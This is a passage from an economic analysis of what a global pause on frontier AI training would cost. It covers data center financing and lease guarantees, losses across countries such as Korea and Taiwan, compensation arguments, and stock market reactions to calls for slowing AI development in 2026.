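Most of the US buildout is still avoidable. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and expects more than $800 billion in 2026. Even if both years' investment went entirely into US AI campuses, it would be only about an eighth of the $10.3 trillion.

The same $1.2 trillion would pay for about 29 one-gigawatt campuses, which gives a rough idea of the total at stake. On the assumptions above, a permanent halt would cost their owners about $40 billion with high inference demand, $360 billion in the middle case and $680 billion with low demand. A one-year pause would cost them about $66 billion on chips in the middle case. These totals leave out other owners, but they also count every dollar as AI spending and assume a training share that is likely above the world average.

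Signed contracts are harder to classify. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the company's filing for its stock market listing, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic canceled an order before anyone made the chips, it would save the money, its supplier would lose the profit, and the materials and labor could be used for something else. If Anthropic had to pay anyway, the payment would be a transfer. The savings would be smaller if construction crews and chip factories sat idle, which would reduce national output.

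### Who pays if the tenant leaves

The big cloud companies could once pay for their data centers from the cash their businesses brought in, but in 2026 their capital spending exceeds that cash for the first time. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shift toward leases, joint ventures, loans repaid from a single project's income, and private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks). As a result, the company using a data center campus often does not own it, and a third party may have promised to cover the lenders' losses.

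According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta, for example, sold 80 percent of its stake in the Hyperion campus, which is about two gigawatts, to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion toward a total cost of about $30 billion. Meta will rent the campus under five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. It can leave at the end of any lease, but the campus then goes up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. If the minimum were $20 billion and the campus sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

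Most of the loss would therefore fall on Meta's shareholders, even though Meta owns only a fifth of the venture. The first lease ends in 2033, so a two-year pause beginning in 2027 would end before Meta could leave. Many similar obligations are hard for investors to see, because the largest cloud companies have about $970 billion in lease commitments and $660 billion of that does not appear on their balance sheets.

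Chip financing puts more of the loss on suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, a chip company that benefits from the sale, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to about $29 billion. The holders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last, so they earn 8.5 percent interest, against 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt.

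If Anthropic stopped paying while the whole loan was outstanding and the chips sold for $12 billion, the protected lenders would receive that money and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $18 billion. The unprotected lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion.

A default like this looks unlikely if Anthropic can still sell inference. At those interest rates, repaying the loan over five years would cost about $8 billion a year. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026 at more than $47 billion, and Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its listing. Anthropic has many other expenses, but a halt would also reduce its need to buy compute for training.

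Developers financed the buildings for Anthropic's chips separately from the chips, borrowing $15.2 billion for five sites that they will lease to Fluidstack, a data center operator. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, the building lease runs for ten years and the chip lease for five, so someone will have to fill the building with newer chips halfway through. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) identifies this kind of mismatch throughout data center finance.

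Guarantees work best when one company fails and the rest of the industry is healthy, but a global halt would affect every company at once. Google might have to pay Fluidstack's rent just as it had too many chips, and Broadcom would be selling Anthropic's chips when there were already too many on the market. Van Nieuwerburgh also expects that if demand fell, cloud companies might move work from rented data centers to ones they own. Independent landlords would then lose tenants first.

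Smaller companies have less protection. Neoclouds, which specialize in renting out AI compute, and similar providers have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, according to the business school Chicago Booth. Their supplier Nvidia has taken on some of the risk by agreeing to buy up to $6.3 billion of unsold capacity from one neocloud, CoreWeave. Even Oracle is vulnerable. According to The Stack, the rating agency S&P Global has warned that demand for Oracle's AI business "could reverse" if frontier developers can't raise outside money, which would probably be harder under a halt.

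### Losses that would happen anyway

The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated in October that if AI companies keep investing at their current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of their infrastructure could be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030. An impairment is a write-down of an asset that is worth less than its value in the accounts. Gartner's scenario does not include a training halt. The risk comes from companies building more than their customers will pay for.

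Data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced investments, the cost of financing them and a 12 percent return. Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, reports that Gartner expects the data centers to bring in no more than $3.6 trillion. Part of the $4.9 trillion shortfall is profit that investors hoped to make, so not all of it would be a loss. This calculation also looks harsh, because it seems to require chips bought in 2030 to earn back their cost that same year. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that annual spending would approach $2 trillion by 2030.

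The losses Gartner estimates, whatever their true size, can't be added to the cost of a pause, because they would happen without one. Suppose overbuilding had already cut the value of the campus's chips from $28 billion to $20 billion. In the middle case, a halt would remove 40 percent of the remaining value, or $8 billion. The halt would then have caused half of the owner's total loss of $16 billion.

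A halt might even prevent some of the losses Gartner forecasts, since about $6 trillion of the roughly $7 trillion it expects AI companies to spend from 2026 to 2030 comes after 2026. MacCarthy and Klaus similarly argue that local opposition to data centers could keep AI companies from building too many and push them to spend less on training, though they admit that concentrating on inference may not succeed as a business strategy. If Gartner's revenue forecast is right, inference demand is probably closer to the low case than the high one, but then the chips would have been worth less even without a halt.

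The neoclouds would be in trouble with or without a halt. Gartner predicts that more than 80 percent of them will stop operating independently by 2030. A halt could make some of them fail sooner, and its cost would then be the business they would have done in the extra years.

### Switching off most of the chips

All of these estimates assume that companies may sell as much inference as customers want. Under the AI Futures Project's strictest option, any compute that outside customers did not use would have to sit idle, as in the example. A rule that shut down most chips would be far more expensive, because it would also stop the work those chips already do.

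If a one-gigawatt campus had to switch off 90 percent of its chips for a year, the owner would lose about $5.0 billion of the chips' value, more than twice the $2.2 billion in the middle case. The loss would no longer depend on the share of chips used for training, and companies like Anthropic would lose the income they need to pay their leases. Defaults would be much more likely, and the buildings would have no obvious new tenants.

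Customers would probably lose more than the owners. In the earlier example of a one-year pause, the loss was only 0.4 percent of output because existing models kept running. If almost all AI use stopped, the loss would approach 2.8 percent, or about $840 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

Most of the chips would still work after the shutdown, since they seldom fail even in heavy use. If chipmakers kept improving their products during a two-year shutdown, the old chips would lose value because much better ones would be available. If chip development stopped too, the old chips would keep more of their value, but customers would wait longer for new ones.

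## Which countries would bear the cost

Most of the data centers that a halt would affect are in the United States, but Asian factories make most of the equipment inside them. The United States would therefore lose less current output than the size of its AI boom suggests, while the economies that supply it could lose a much larger share of their output.

### Furman's simulation of the US boom

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) how much the boom has added to US output so far. His estimate comes from FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting since 1996.

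He counted only the spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction that exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75 percent of it goes to imports (close to 90 percent for computers and about 10 percent for construction). He then reran the model with the rise in AI share prices, because people spend more when their shares are worth more.

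| Effect by the third quarter of 2026 | US output | Unemployment rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data center boom alone | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Boom plus share gains | +0.6% | −0.3 points |

The model works about the same in both directions. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, leaving output roughly $250 billion a year lower than it would have been. The IMF forecasts US growth of 2.3 percent for 2027, so a loss of that size would not cause a recession.

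Two other estimates support the share-price part. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs puts the effect of AI share gains on consumer spending at 0.25 percent of GDP over the past year. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents for each dollar their shares gain. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in share values would cut spending by $81 billion, or 0.24 percent of GDP.

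Furman calls FRB/US "just one model, not the definitive truth". His simulation also covers only spending, so it leaves out the loss of any productivity that AI would have added.

### Why others credit AI with half of US growth

Torsten Slok of Apollo estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). That is more than half of total growth, which was a little over 2 percent. Furman calculated that, without data centers and information technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

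That 2025 calculation removes a category of spending from GDP and leaves everything else unchanged, so it ignores the imports that the spending paid for. GDP measures production inside a country. When a company installs $100 million of Taiwanese servers, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP doesn't change. The extra spending equaled 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 point of that went on imported equipment, which leaves about 0.3 points spent on domestic production.

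It also assumes that the workers and money now going into data centers would otherwise do nothing. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, criticizes this assumption in reply to a reader who feared that an international slowdown would severely damage the economy. Furman's data partly support this criticism. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24, and over the past year spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13 percent. Part of that activity could return if data centers stopped competing for builders and loans, but it would take time because new projects have to be planned before construction can start.

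Furman's 0.6 percent built up over more than two years. That is a little over a quarter of a percentage point a year, or about an eighth of US growth.

University of Hawaii economists conclude that without the AI boom the United States would be growing more slowly but would not be in recession, according to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026). The title of Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* gives the opposite view, but a ban on data centers would stop far more activity than a ban on training would.

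### Korea, Taiwan and the other suppliers

If American spending on AI equipment fell back to its old trend, foreign suppliers would lose roughly $330 billion in sales each year, or about one percent of US GDP. A pause that did not restrict inference would probably cost them less, because growing demand for inference would eventually require new chips.

The suppliers are mostly in East Asia. Federal Reserve staff (2026) calculate that about 90 percent of the equipment that US high-tech industries buy comes from abroad. AI-related goods made up 23 percent of all US imports in 2025, according to a Minneapolis Fed study described in Fortune (2026). The United States and China together account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). A global limit would need both to take part, so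 it would hit the suppliers' two main markets at once.

South Korea publishes unusually quick figures on its exposure. Chips made up 49 percent of its exports in October, and its central bank expects them to supply about half of this year's growth, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's chip-driven growth faces risks from potential US data center curbs*. Customs data in 冯 (2026), in *AI“金丝雀”拉响警报*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, show $27.5 billion of chip exports in the first 20 days of that month. Over a full year, that pace would bring in about $500 billion, equal to roughly a quarter of Korea's GDP. (Not all of these chips go into AI, and the figure is sales, which include the cost of imported materials.)

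Investors have already reacted to the possibility of restrictions on data centers, a different kind of limit from a cap on training. Korea's main share index fell 10.4 percent in three trading sessions after the US midterm elections in November raised fears of such restrictions.

The Bank of Korea has modeled a slowdown in American technology companies' AI spending in 2027. It assumed that Korean chip prices would fall by 10 percent, and estimated that chip exports would be $50–100 billion below forecast and growth 0.4 points lower. The effect on growth is surprisingly small given that the export shortfall equals 2.5 to 5 percent of GDP, probably because growth figures adjust for prices. If a factory sells the same number of chips for less, its output is unchanged but Korea's income falls. Most of that lost income would stay with the buyers, many of them American, so for the world it is largely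 a transfer.

Taiwan may have even more at stake. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research forecasts growth of 10.38 percent for 2026 and names the AI boom as a major uncertainty (Chuang, 2026, *TIER lifts Taiwan 2026 growth forecast and flags AI bubble risks*). Taiwan grew by around 3 percent a year for most of the 2010s. A return to that rate would cut growth by about 7 percentage points, though AI does not account for all of the difference.

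Neil Shearing, chief economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, similarly judged in November that Taiwan and Korea were more likely than the US to feel the effects of a pullback in AI investment, which he estimated would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) adds that long construction times would spread the US adjustment over a longer period, as long as customers still wanted AI services.

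### Scenarios for an AI slump

The largest estimates come from scenarios in which trouble spreads from AI to the rest of the financial system. In its October outlook, the IMF described a crash in which AI earns much less than investors expect. US investment and Asian exports fall, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) reports that both rich and poor countries lose, and that the IMF did not say how likely the crash is.

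In a scenario from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, which the Yicai article also covers, the US does worst among the large economies because its share prices and technology investment collapse. The euro area suffers partly because the euro rises against the dollar, which makes European exports more expensive. Canada and Mexico suffer because they sell so much to the US.

Bloomberg's scenario is the closest to a training halt because it includes a temporary stop to data center investment. It also includes a 20 percent fall in US shares, more expensive credit and a sharp rise in uncertainty, according to 冯 (2026), in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险*. The OECD's December scenario combines an AI-driven fall in share prices with persistently high energy prices, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026). AI therefore accounts for only part of the result.

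| Forecaster | What goes wrong | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital Economics | AI investment pulls back | US growth 0.3 points lower |
| Furman | AI investment returns to trend and share gains disappear | US growth 0.5 points lower in the first year, 0.25 in the second |
| Bank of Korea | Chip prices fall by 10% | Korean growth 0.4 points lower in 2027 |
| Oxford Economics | Shares and technology investment slump | 2028 output 2% lower in the US and 1.4% lower in the euro area |
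| Bloomberg | Shares fall by 20%, credit tightens, data center investment stops for a time | World output 1.3% lower in the first year, US growth close to zero |
| IMF | AI disappoints and investors lose confidence | World growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |
| OECD | Shares fall and energy stays expensive | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |

None of these is a forecast of what a pause would do. In the IMF's crash scenario, AI has proved less useful or less profitable than customers and investors hoped. During a pause, they might want it as much as ever, and the companies selling it would still have income. But a pause would affect every developer at once, and investors might not know when it would end. A short pause with a fixed end date and no limit on inference would probably do damage closer to Furman's estimate, while an open-ended halt that also stopped construction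 could come closer to Bloomberg's.

A limit might also prevent one cause of a slump. The IMF noted that investors could lose confidence if an advanced AI program ran out of control or someone used one in a destructive cyberattack. The OECD estimates that a single serious AI failure could cost the United States $11 billion to $85 billion.

The cost would also depend on when a limit began. Hatzius of Goldman Sachs expects AI's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, because growth depends on how fast investment rises, and he expects the rise to slow. Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall in 2028 even without a limit, so a pause that began then would interrupt a smaller boom.

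### Where the forgone benefits fall

The suppliers' losses would come within months. Other countries would miss gains because stronger models arrive late, and those missed gains would build up over years.

The United States would probably lose the most money, because it uses a great deal of AI and owns most of the companies selling it. Furman told a journalist that he expects AI to help raise US productivity growth from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year (冯 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). If all of that extra growth came a year late, output would be 1 percent lower, or about $330 billion a year. A pause on training would cost less because, according to Furman, people use only a small part of what existing models can do.

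American companies would also lose the profits from selling stronger models abroad, and their foreign shareholders would bear part of that loss. Bloomberg's Nicole Gorton-Caratelli points out that countries with trade surpluses have invested much of that surplus in American assets, and that since 2024 foreign buyers have increasingly chosen shares and corporate bonds over government debt.

The US lead over China is harder to price, and losing it would be largely a transfer from one country to the other.

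For China, the wording of the limit could matter more than its length. Suppose Chinese developers need about a year to catch up with American ones, and a limit lasts two years. Under a cap at the current American level, they could catch up in the first year and then wait out the second. China would lose one year of progress, the United States would lose two, and the gap would close. If the limit instead stopped each developer from training anything better than its own best model, both countries would lose two years and the gap would remain. An American government would presumably prefer the second version and a Chinese one the first, which would make the wording difficult to negotiate in a treaty.

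The cap might help China less than this example suggests. Chinese companies learn partly from American models, as the AI Futures Project argues, and the cap would stop new ones from appearing. But matching an existing model is easier than inventing a better one, so Chinese companies would probably still catch up somewhat.

The Gulf states have few frontier developers but ambitious plans for data centers. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would cost about $205 billion at US prices. A halt would cost the country only the profit it hoped to earn on any unbuilt part of the campus. That profit may matter more to the region than it did a year ago. Because of the war with Iran, the IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3 percent this year and those of Kuwait and Qatar by at least 10 percent, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026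 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). These governments have less oil money to spend on AI, but they also have more reason to want income that doesn't depend on tanker shipments.

Europe mainly buys frontier AI from American companies, so it has less profit to lose, but it would lose some productivity. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports an OECD estimate that wider and more intensive use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Delaying all of that gain by a year would leave output 0.2 to 0.6 percent lower. However, most of the gain depends on wider use, and most firms that have adopted AI have yet to reorganize their work around it. A European developer behind the frontier could also use a cap to catch up, as a Chinese one could.

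### Low-income countries

The poorest countries own almost no AI infrastructure and sell little equipment for it, but a slump would still affect them by weakening world demand. The IMF finds that energy importers outside the AI supply chain, including many low-income countries, already face the hardest conditions of any group.

Developing countries could forgo large benefits. In a district with one doctor for 50,000 people, a model that gives sound medical advice may help patients who would otherwise get no care, whereas an American patient might use it to save a trip to the clinic. But there is little research on the size of the gain. Kose and Stamm (2026) note in the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* that most studies of AI and growth cover the United States and other advanced economies. They give reasons to expect smaller gains elsewhere, including weaker digital infrastructure,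 fewer jobs that AI can affect, and models that may need a lot of adapting because they were trained mainly on English text.

Much of that work could continue during a training pause. Engineers could still adapt existing models to Swahili or Bengali if the rules allowed fine-tuning, and governments could improve mobile networks. For the next few years, better access to today's models might help these countries more than a stronger model that few of their people could use.

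Medicine is the main exception. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If stronger AI would lead to a treatment that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay in reaching patients would mean 60,000 more deaths. That is about as many as in the earlier cancer example, but the estimated loss in dollars is much smaller. An American VSL of $10 million, scaled down to a country with a hundredth of US income per person, becomes $100,000, so the 60,000 deaths are valued at $6 billion instead of $600 billion. An estimate of a pause's global cost in dollars will therefore give very little weight to what happens to the world's poorest people.

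The same is true of the benefits. Low-income countries have about 8 percent of the world's population and well under 1 percent of its output. If AI killed everyone, they would suffer about 8 percent of the deaths, though they would have received hardly any of the profits from building it.

### Who should compensate whom

The practical case for compensation is that a global limit needs countries to join and stay in. Korea and Taiwan could lose years of exceptional growth for a benefit shared with everyone, and a country that refused to join would get the same protection without giving up that growth. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a precedent. Its richer members set up a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay for substitutes, which made it much easier for those countries to take part.

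The loss looks affordable. Foreign suppliers might lose $330 billion in yearly sales, which is less than 0.3 percent of world output. Their actual loss would be smaller because they would spend less on materials and could sell some chips to other customers.

One objection to compensating suppliers is that they have already had a windfall. The Korean government expects record tax revenue this year, 28 percent more than in 2025, and is using part of it to support AI and chip infrastructure. Investors in a boom know that it may end, and governments don't usually pay exporters when demand falls. A promise of compensation could also encourage companies to build factories they would otherwise have considered too risky. A treaty could reduce that problem by limiting compensation to factories that existed before negotiations began, and by paying for retraining and conversion instead of lost profits.

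A more basic objection is that people who create a danger have no right to payment for stopping. On this view, frontier developers and their shareholders owe compensation to the billions of people they put at risk without their consent, and low-income countries have the strongest claim because they receive so little in return. Defenders of AI development can answer that these countries would also get cheaper medicine and expertise, much as they got mobile phones that they didn't invent. That answer is convincing only if the benefits reach those countries and the risk is small.

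Developers could compensate poor countries in kind, using chips freed by a training halt to offer existing models at cost or help adapt them to local languages. This would cost the developers little if the chips would otherwise sit idle. It would do little for Korea or Taiwan, which would have too few buyers for new chips.

### Losses and risk by country

An asterisk marks a cell based on a published estimate or scenario, though none of these studies modeled a global pause directly. The other entries in the middle columns are judgments. The last column, calculated from population, shows how many expected deaths each country would avoid if a limit lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point.

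| Country or group | Short-run loss | Long-run forgone gain from a one-year delay | Expected deaths avoided per point of risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.3–0.5 points of growth in the first year; more in a financial crash* | 0.4–12.5% of output by 2030 in Anthropic's scenarios, if everything comes a year late* | 3.4 million |
| South Korea | 0.4 points of growth, plus lower export income* | Moderate; chip sales could recover later | 0.5 million |
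| Taiwan | Probably the largest relative to its economy | Moderate; chip sales could recover later | 0.2 million |
| China | Moderate, since it imports many of its chips | Smaller under a cap that lets it catch up | 14 million |
| Euro area | Up to 1.4% of output in a slump* | At most 0.2–0.6% of output, on the OECD's range* | 3.5 million |
| Gulf states | Canceled projects, mostly before the money is spent | A possible source of income besides oil | 0.6 million |
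| Low-income countries | Small, mainly through weaker world demand | Small in dollars, possibly large in health | 6.5 million |

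## How markets priced a slowdown on 14 September 2026

The slump scenarios rest on economists' assumptions about how investors would react to bad news. A small sample of actual reactions comes from Monday, September 14, 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower frontier development and Altman and Musk agreed. AI hardware companies around the world lost value, while several of their biggest customers gained.

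The closing figures below come from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) and The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The SK Hynix figure comes from Moadel's *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff* (2026). The figures for the four cloud and social media companies are based on mid-morning prices from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

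| Company | Business | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| AMD | AI chips | −4% |
| Arm, Marvell, Applied Materials | Chip design and equipment | −7.1% to −9.7% |
| Micron, Sandisk | Memory chips | about −5% |
| SK Hynix (Korea) | Memory chips | about −7% |
| ASML (Netherlands) | Chipmaking machines | −6% |
| SoftBank (Japan) | Major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Alphabet | Cloud, AI models | almost +2% |
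| Microsoft | Cloud, software | +1.6% |
| Meta | Social media, AI models | +1.4% |
| Amazon | Cloud, retail | −1.6% |
| Intuit, Adobe, Autodesk | Business software | +5.3% to +7.8% |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto, Okta | Cybersecurity | +12% to +14% |

The S&P 500 index of large US companies lost only 0.5 percent, and more of its shares rose than fell. The sector that includes Alphabet and Meta closed 2.79 percent higher, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), so both companies probably kept their gains.

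### Why a buyer of chips might gain

Gil Luria, a technology analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Microsoft, Amazon and Google must keep building data centers as long as AI keeps improving exponentially. If progress slowed, they could stop building and "just digest what they have". Revenue would keep coming in while spending fell. Luria compared this to Amazon's cutback in warehouse construction after the pandemic, which increased its cash flow.

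Reuters' *Democrats' midterm sweep fuels $750 billion Big Tech rally* (2026) puts the technology giants' planned capital spending for 2026 at more than $740 billion. A company could cut its spending even without a global limit on AI, but it would risk losing customers to rivals that kept spending. MacCarthy and Klaus call the race to train better models a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

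Suppose two companies split $200 billion of yearly income equally, and a better model costs $40 billion to train. If only one company trains the model, it takes $60 billion of income from the other.

| Yearly profit | Both train | Only A trains | Neither trains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | $60 billion | $120 billion | $100 billion |
| Company B | $60 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

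A and B each earn more by training, whatever the other does, so both train and each makes $60 billion. A limit that stopped both from training would raise each company's profit by $40 billion and cost their chip supplier up to $80 billion in sales.

The example assumes that better models only move customers from one company to the other. If they also add more than $80 billion a year to customer spending, both companies do better with the race than without it. Luria's argument therefore works only if investors expect the next generation of models to earn less than it costs.

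Dan Ives, another technology analyst, gave a different reason to expect Meta to gain. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could catch up, and that Chinese companies had no plans to stop. (Z.AI, a Chinese developer, had raised $5 billion over the weekend.) Luria's account explains both Meta's rise and the fall in chip shares, while Ives's makes the fall look like a mistake, because developers who are catching up still need chips.

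### Testing the day as an event study

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a share's movement a piece of news caused. They subtract the movement they would have expected without the news:

abnormal return = actual return − *β* × market return

Here *β* is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent. If Nvidia's *β* is 2, a market fall of 0.48 percent would normally take 0.96 percent off its price, which leaves an abnormal return of about −2.4 percent. Nvidia often moves that much on a day without major news, so the difference in returns between companies that sell chips and companies that buy them is better evidence that markets priced in a slowdown than Nvidia's fall alone.

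There was other bad news that day, but most of it had faded by the close. Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel in the morning but closed 1 percent higher, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5 percent but ended only 0.02 percentage points above Friday's. Traders also saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on Wednesday. Higher oil prices and borrowing costs also can't easily explain why Adobe rose while Arm fell.

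SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13.2 percent (凤凰网, *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%*, 2026). This drop is harder to interpret because Altman said that same weekend that OpenAI would probably not list its shares until 2027, which delays the return SoftBank was waiting for. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the center of the debate, had not yet listed, so they had no share price that could react.

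Amodei's essay made a limit more likely, but it also warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Cybersecurity stocks presumably jumped because of that warning, which would have lifted them even if nobody had mentioned slowing down.

Most importantly, the call was not binding. Luria noted that the labs had not announced a moratorium on training: "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." Kerry Craig of JPMorgan Asset Management expected the news to affect sentiment more than earnings until companies cut their spending plans or delayed models. According to APA, Timothy Arcuri of UBS called the news a significant new risk for chip companies but did not expect a drastic slowdown, because the leading labs had just committed to large new infrastructure projects.

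Investors were therefore pricing a small change in the chance of a limit:

abnormal return = change in the probability of a limit × loss if it happens

Nvidia's 2.4 percent fall implies a loss of 48 percent under an actual limit if the weekend's events raised the probability of a limit by 5 percentage points, but only 12 percent if they raised it by 20 points. Nobody measured the change in probability, so the day's price moves indicate the direction of the effect on each group of companies but give no usable estimate of its size. Investors' fears didn't hold the market back for long. By October 6 the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, had reached a record high, about 5 percent above its September 14 close.

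### The November fall and its disputed cause

Technology shares fell much further in November, after Democrats swept the midterm elections and voters in ten states backed local restrictions on data centers. This news was about limits on construction, which raise the price of compute by making existing data centers scarce. A training limit would lower the price, because chips used for training would become available for inference.

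On November 4 investors seemed to welcome scarcity. Amazon's shares rose as much as 7.4 percent, and Reuters quoted the strategist Art Hogan as saying of the large companies' data centers that "those assets are more valuable now". Shares of smaller cloud companies, which depend on debt to expand, fell 6 to 13 percent. US shares then lost roughly $3 trillion in value on November 5, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026).

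| Change on November 5 | |
| --- | --- |
| Nasdaq | −5.5% |
| S&P 500 | −4.4% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −12% |
| Nvidia | −9% |
| AMD | −17% |
| CoreWeave | −10% |
| Microsoft | −3.6% |
| Amazon and Alphabet | −2.2% each |

These figures are from *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). The hyperscalers also fell this time, but less than the market. With a *β* of 1, Amazon and Alphabet had an abnormal return of +2.2 percent, so investors still preferred the buyers of chips to the sellers.

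Trump blamed the crash on the Democrats' victory. MacCarthy and Klaus say this rewrites history and argue that investors had already lost faith in AI's revenue. In mid-October Gartner published its estimate that AI infrastructure would earn far less than it cost, and CoreWeave's shares soon fell 17 percent. Anthropic also lowered its target valuation from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion before listing its shares.

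The timing partly supports each side. On November 5 the Nasdaq closed nearly 12 percent below its October record, but about 7 points of that fall had come before the day began. CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since the peak. By then, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default for a year cost a record $1.27 million, a price that reflects doubt about whether the company could repay. Shares were also still falling after investors had had time to absorb the election. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) describes another rout in the week to November 20. Choe's *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026) reports that on November 24 AI companies, including the newly listed Anthropic, pulled the market down even though much of the rest of it rose.

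Weak revenue does not explain why so much of the loss came in the two days after the vote, or why companies that need new construction fell so hard. Vistra, a power company, lost 14 percent on November 4. UBS estimated that building pauses could put about 30 percent of the US data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk, which is a plausible reason to sell. Weak revenue and expected regulation probably reinforced each other, since a delay is most harmful to a company that can barely service its debt. Only the losses caused by expected regulation count as a cost of a limit, and nobody has separated them from the rest.

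### A model in which hyperscalers lose a third of their value

In May 2026 a private investor, worried about a portfolio of AI shares, published a model of how a real pause would affect the market. In the model, an international agency imposes drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed, and moderate rules afterwards hold progress to half of what it would otherwise have been.

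| Sector | Immediate change | After one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers | −69% | −64% |
| Chips | −56% | −50% |
| AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Hyperscalers | −34% | −24% |
| Large US companies outside AI | −12% | −1% |
| All of the above | −28% | −18% |

In this model everyone loses, though chipmakers lose more than hyperscalers, as they did in September. Everyone loses mainly because AI would have earned so much without the pause. The model assumes that economic growth climbs to 30 percent a year by 2040 and that AI revenue rises from $570 billion in 2026 to $200 trillion. If shareholders expected anything like that, a hyperscaler's savings on chips would be trivial next to the sales it lost. This is the case in the two-company example where better models enlarge the market by far more than they cost.

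The rules that follow the pause also cause much of the loss. With a simple two-year delay, AI revenue in 2040 would be about $100 trillion, the level it would otherwise have reached in 2038. In the model it is $26 trillion, because progress never returns to full speed. That helps explain why large US shares fall almost as much for a one-year pause (27.5 percent) as for a four-year one (29.6 percent). Panic also accounts for part of the immediate fall, since in the model investors overreact at first and some sell because they bought with borrowed money.

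Large US shares still fall under less dramatic assumptions, but by less. They drop 19 percent if AI is just one important technology among several and most of its value comes from existing models, and 36 percent at the other extreme. The precision of all these numbers is doubtful. The same model run produces an implied loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, more than ten times the combined value of every company in the table before the pause, so the percentages can't follow directly from the revenue forecasts.

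The difference between a call for a slowdown and a law imposing one does not fully explain why the model disagrees with September's share prices. If the weekend raised the chance of such a pause by 4.3 percentage points, the model's losses imply that chip shares should have fallen 2.4 percent, which matches Nvidia's abnormal return, and hyperscalers 1.5 percent. Most hyperscalers rose. Investors in September either had a much milder slowdown in mind or did not expect AI revenue to explode. If they did not expect explosive revenue growth, even a strict pause would cost shareholders less than in the model.

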